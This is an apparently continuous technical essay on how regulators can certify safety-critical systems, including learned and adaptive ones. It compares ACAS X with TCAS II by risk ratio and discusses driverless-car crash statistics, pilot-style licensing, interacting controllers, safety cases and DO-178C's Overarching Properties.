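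ACAS X has no such rules, only the table that engineers computed from a Markov decision process. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the calculation penalized near collisions heavily and alerts lightly. The deployed table is deterministic even though the model behind it is probabilistic. The aircraft's computer only looks up the answer, so the same sensor data always produce the same advice.

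The usual measure for comparing such systems is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 0 would mean the system prevents all of these near collisions, and a ratio above 1 would mean it causes more than it prevents. In simulated encounters, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a ratio of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. Of every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without a system, about 90 would remain with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X, which is 46% fewer than with TCAS. Their text gives the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remains with ACAS X. They also reported that ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but 38%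 more when aircraft approached parallel runways, a situation the design model did not represent.

These results probably overstate ACAS X's performance, because its developers had tuned it over six rounds against the same models and data. It still did better than TCAS II in later validation studies. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023) reports that in a recent one, ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners, was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II if both pilots obeyed and 47% safer if one did not, with about 60% fewer alerts.

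Regulators accepted this kind of evidence. EASA described ACAS Xa as the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to the current TCAS II in European airspace. European rules have let airliners carry either system since 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. Regulators could therefore use one outcome measure to approve ACAS Xa's computed table on the same terms as TCAS II's handwritten rules.

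Both programs are deterministic, which weakens this precedent for non-deterministic software, but the aircraft that carry them do not behave repeatably. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* simulated one encounter 20 times with small random sensor errors, while one pilot ignored all advice. The aircraft nearly collided in 13 runs with TCAS II and in five with ACAS Xa. They passed 1,380 feet apart vertically in one TCAS run and 53 feet apart in another. An observer who could not see the sensor errors would call TCAS non-deterministic, and the risk ratio still works despite this variation.

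### What the risk ratio depends on

A risk ratio depends on the simulated pilots and traffic as well as the system. The standard pilot in these studies responds after exactly five seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g. The same 2023 study varied the timing and strength of this response in encounters with turns or changes of vertical speed. The share of near collisions that the system failed to prevent rose by 13% to 30% for TCAS II and by 34% to 600% for ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa still did better than TCAS II, except in encounters that combined turns with changes of vertical speed.

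Real pilots vary more than that. In US radar data on 80,955 encounters near large airports, pilots followed an initial instruction to climb or descend only 62% of the time. If each pilot independently has a 10% chance of ignoring all advice, both ignore it in 1% of encounters, so at least 1% of near collisions remain whichever system the aircraft carry. When both pilots obeyed, at most 0.4% remained in the simulations. The usual validation method omits the case in which both pilots ignore the advice.

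The mix of traffic also matters, because a system can cause a near collision between aircraft that would have passed safely. Suppose an old system fails to prevent 5 of every 1,000 near collisions and causes 0.25 in every 1,000 safe encounters. A new one fails to prevent 4 and causes 0.8. (The proportions are within the ranges that the 2023 study found for TCAS II and ACAS Xa.)

| Safe encounters for each near collision | Old system: risk ratio | New system: risk ratio |
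|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0053 | 0.0048 |
| 10 | 0.0075 | 0.0120 |

The new system is better in the first row and worse in the second, although neither system has changed. A pass limit on the risk ratio therefore needs a stated mix of encounters and pilot model, just as an error bound for a neural network needs a stated mix of images.

### Comparing driverless cars with people

Cars can be assessed on real outcomes instead of simulated ones. Waymo, a US company that runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November 2026. The resulting ratio of 0.18 compares one fleet's crash rate with an estimated rate for other drivers in other cars, whereas the risk ratio compares the same journeys with and without the system.

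The result therefore depends heavily on how comparable the human driving is. Human drivers may use different roads at different times, and their average includes drunk drivers and badly maintained cars. But some human crashes are never recorded, which makes people look safer than they are. Waymo also did the analysis itself. Only a large error in the human benchmark would change the conclusion, though. If the benchmark were twice the true human rate, the reduction would still be 64%, and the benchmark would have to be more than five times the true rate to eliminate it.

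The result is much weaker evidence about deaths. Even 270 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million that RAND calculated were needed. The fleet also changed over those miles. If Waymo updated its software during that period, the average covers more than one version, and the newest version drove only some of the miles.

### Why not license software as pilots are licensed?

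Authorities already approve human pilots, who are adaptive and non-deterministic, on their outward performance, without tracing their decisions to individual neurons. An examiner watches the applicant handle a sample of manoeuvres and emergencies, and the pilot returns for later checks. The National Research Council committee expected something similar for autonomous systems, which would probably have to respond quickly and correctly to a large number of questions and situations.

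The examination itself proves very little. An applicant who completes 20 independent tasks without a failure has shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 14%. If the applicant has also flown 1,500 hours without an accident, the same arithmetic gives a limit of one accident in 500 hours. Nobody would board an airliner on that evidence alone. Passengers can reasonably trust a licence because examiners know a great deal about people in general:

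- Someone who can land at ten airports can usually land at an eleventh.
- A pilot sees roughly what the examiner sees, and tends to notice when something makes no sense.
- Pilots don't want to die.
- Two pilots often make different mistakes, so one can catch the other's.

None of these assumptions carries over to a neural network without separate evidence. A network that handles ten runways may fail on an eleventh because of a shadow, and may still report high confidence. The last assumption matters most for a fleet. A pilot who misunderstands an unusual runway marking endangers one aircraft, but a network's error may recur on every aircraft that uses it.

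Software is also easier to test than a pilot in some ways. Testers can run a frozen program through millions of simulations, and the result applies to every identical copy, whereas one pilot's test shows little about another pilot. The analogy therefore supports testing a system by its performance, but the examination would have to be far larger than a pilot's, and developers would have to supply evidence for what examiners take for granted about people.

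The committee also noted that twentieth-century rules could assess the aircraft and the crew separately because the crew exercised nearly all the judgement. When software shares the decisions, a good pilot and a good program can each pass a separate assessment and still work badly together.

### Equivalent to what?

Regulators often express the outcome approach as an "equivalent level of safety", meaning that a new system must be as safe as what it replaces. The phrase doesn't specify whose safety counts. The committee pointed out that many existing standards protect the people on board, while an unmanned aircraft endangers people on the ground and in other aircraft. If an unmanned aircraft crashes once in 100,000 hours and one crash in 1,000 kills somebody, it has one fatal crash in 100 million hours. It could still qualify as equivalent to a crewed aircraft that crashes less often if the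 authority counts deaths rather than crashes.

It also doesn't specify which system to compare with. A collision avoidance system with a risk ratio of 0.2 would prevent 80% of the near collisions that would occur without one, but it would leave more than twice as many as TCAS did in the 2012 simulations.

Even with a suitable baseline, systems with the same average death rate can pose very different risks. Suppose one system causes ten accidents a year, each killing one person, while another averages one accident every ten years, killing 100. Both kill ten people a year on average, but the second has a 74% chance of causing no deaths over three years, and so of appearing perfectly safe. Identical software makes rare accidents with many deaths more likely, because one fault can affect a whole fleet.

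Some people can also be worse off even when the average improves. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance, two of them at a particular kind of junction, and driverless cars would have 18 over the same distance, six of them at such junctions. Injury crashes would fall by 82% overall but triple at those junctions.

Authorities can deal with both problems without examining how a system works. They can set a separate limit for each level of severity, as the FAA does for failures of aircraft systems, and require results for each important condition. But severe accidents are rare, and dividing the data by condition leaves less evidence for each condition, so the most important limits are the hardest to check by counting outcomes.

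### When systems react to each other

Two systems that pass separately can fail as a pair. Suppose two aircraft on the same route adjust the gap between them every ten seconds. An old controller corrects 80% of any error in the gap. A new one corrects 130%, so it overshoots.

| Who reacts | Error remaining after each correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller only | 20% | Settles |
| New controller only | −30% | Settles |
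| Old and old | −60% | Settles |
| Old and new | −110% | Swings ever more widely |

Neither controller uses chance or changes its settings. The new controller's engineers would have missed the problem if they had tested it only against aircraft that did not react.

TCAS prevents one such conflict by coordinating manoeuvres between aircraft. When it alerts a pilot about another aircraft with TCAS, it sends that aircraft a message not to climb or not to descend. If both aircraft select incompatible manoeuvres at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number has to reverse. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that ACAS X for large airliners would use the same mechanism, because it would operate in the same airspace as TCAS for years.

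TCAS coordinates its advice between aircraft, but pilots may not follow it. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS directed one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The pilot directed to climb instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the pilot who was following it, but its rules at the time did not allow for this situation.

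Each new type of collision avoidance system adds to the number of pairs that need testing. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the FAA now permits four variants alongside older TCAS II units. These five types make 15 possible pairs, not counting pairs that include an aircraft with no such system. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* simulated only pairs in which both aircraft carried the same system, so its results do not cover a mixed fleet.

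Outcome tests can include these interactions if the simulated traffic reacts realistically. For a system that adapts, testers would also have to vary what each aircraft had learned, and two aircraft that interacted stably in the first year might not do so in the fifth.

### The case for extra criteria

People who want extra criteria for non-deterministic systems can argue that outcomes often come too late to inform approval. Nobody can observe a failure rate of one in a billion hours before approval, but engineers can measure a stability margin or an error bound on a prototype. The X-15, for example, returned safely from almost all of its flights, so a count of outcomes would have looked encouraging for years, but engineers could have seen from the design that its adaptive controller worked with almost no gain margin.

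"Non-deterministic" is a poor label for the systems that need the criteria. A frozen neural network is deterministic in the ideal case, so a rule for non-deterministic systems would not cover it, even though nobody can fully specify what the network should do. The rule would cover a route planner that picks at random among ten thoroughly checked routes, though that planner might need very little extra evidence. Extra demands on new technology can also keep a worse system in service. If regulators had required evidence for ACAS Xa that they never required for TCAS II, and had rejected ACAS Xa only because it lacked that evidence, airliners would have kept TCAS II, the system with more near collisions.

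It would make more sense to attach each criterion to the feature that creates the need for it:

| Feature | Criterion it calls for |
|---|---|
| Chance affects the response | A maximum failure probability, with a stated confidence |
| Settings change in use | Limits that hold for every permitted setting |
| Behaviour comes from training data | An error bound for the stated operating conditions |
| Other systems react to it | Tests with each type of system it will meet |

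The last row would apply to a conventional autopilot, and the last two rows would apply to a frozen network. A developer could not avoid a criterion by calling the system deterministic.

Even the right list of properties would not establish safety by itself, because it contains no argument that the tests for those properties are good enough. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, argue that robustness and generalisation are relevant to whether a learned component behaves as intended, but not sufficient. A developer has to state how much of each the system needs, show that it has that much, and explain why the tests are good enough to establish this.

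### One argument with different evidence

A safety case, which UL 4600 already requires for driverless cars, sets out an explicit argument that a system is safe. *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) proposed using one where DO-178B did not fit. Under the usual process, analysts look for hazards in a description of the system, and DO-178B then makes sure that the software matches the description exactly. An adaptive controller departs from any such description by design, because it learns some of its behaviour in flight. Rushby wanted developers to show directly that the finished software preserved safety.

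The evidence needed would depend on when the controller adapts. If it adapts all the time, the developer might prove that the aircraft is safe for any values the controller could learn, so that learning affects only performance. If it takes over only when the aircraft would otherwise crash, weaker evidence that it works may be enough, since a failed attempt would make the outcome little worse. But the developer then needs very strong evidence that it won't take over by mistake.

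Suppose one flight in a million needs the adaptive mode, and the mode saves half of those flights. It then prevents one crash in every two million flights. If one in 100 needless takeovers causes a crash, needless takeovers must occur on fewer than one flight in 20,000 for the mode to prevent more crashes than it causes.

Such mistakes happen in conventional systems too. In 1997 the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset when their flight displays reset. The aircraft's fault detection had rejected a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible, but the reading was correct. Rushby suggested that monitors should check the assumptions in the safety case, since a system can be in serious trouble without violating any of its detailed software requirements. In this case, the assumption that no real roll would be that fast was false.

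DO-178C contains an argument too, but doesn't state it. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed it from the text. At its simplest, for level D software, it runs like this:

1. A separate safety process has put everything necessary for safety into the system requirements.
2. The high-level software requirements correctly refine those system requirements.
3. The executable code satisfies the high-level requirements.
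4. The software therefore performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

Much of the remaining material supports confidence in these steps, including planning, version control and everything that differs between levels A and B. A learned component can break the reconstructed argument even if its code satisfies its requirements completely, as in step 3. If nobody can write down what a runway looks like, the earlier steps no longer guarantee that those requirements contain everything necessary for safety.

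Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C often gives no reason why a set of objectives is enough. The committee that wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why they were necessary, and even less on why each belonged at a particular level. This makes it hard to decide what could replace an objective that a new technology cannot meet.

The Overarching Properties, which the FAA's research on a level A runway system applied, are meant to suit any technology. They grew out of an FAA workshop in 2015, and Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives their definitions. The last two columns are examples of evidence that a developer might offer:

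| Property | What the developer must show | Fixed-gain pitch controller | Learned runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written behaviour correctly and completely records what is wanted, including for safety | Review of the requirements | Review of the requirements and operating conditions; checks that the images represent them |
| Correctness | The product does what was written, under foreseeable operating conditions | Tests based on requirements | An error bound from fresh images; tests on the aircraft's computer |
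| Innocuity | Nothing else in the product has an unacceptable effect | Search for code that serves no requirement | Tests on images without a runway; a monitor that switches the detector off |

This approach comes closest to a single criterion for both kinds of system. The properties do not mention determinism and can accommodate the other two approaches. A limit on harm, such as a maximum risk ratio, becomes part of the intended behaviour, and a stability margin or error bound becomes part of the evidence that the product achieves it.

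Engineers have tried the properties on several learned components. Daw and Holloway describe a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's backup power supply. Its developers could not fully establish intent or correctness, because their data were not representative enough, but they did establish innocuity. They could therefore argue that the network would do no unacceptable harm, but not that it would work, a difference that a single pass mark would have hidden.

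The properties are much less definite than a pass limit. Holloway acknowledges that their sufficiency is an assumption nobody has conclusively demonstrated. The working group also tried to write fixed criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but turned to explicit arguments after case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in the criteria. The developer of a new kind of system now has to propose the detailed objectives as well as meet them, and the authority has to judge both the objectives and whether the system meets them.

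An authority can get that judgement wrong, because a long argument can be plausible and still contain a flaw. Rushby himself raised this objection, noting that reviewers had found flaws in several published safety cases and that a prescriptive standard at least sets a minimum. Attempts to quantify an argument's strength have not solved the problem. Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods and showed that every one could give implausible results when they altered its inventors' examples.

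Traditional standards have a better record, since airliner software has been very safe under them. But Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether the standards work. Cautious designs, experienced engineers and backup systems could explain the good record as much as the objectives in DO-178C do. A developer who met the same objectives with a neural network therefore could not count on the same safety.
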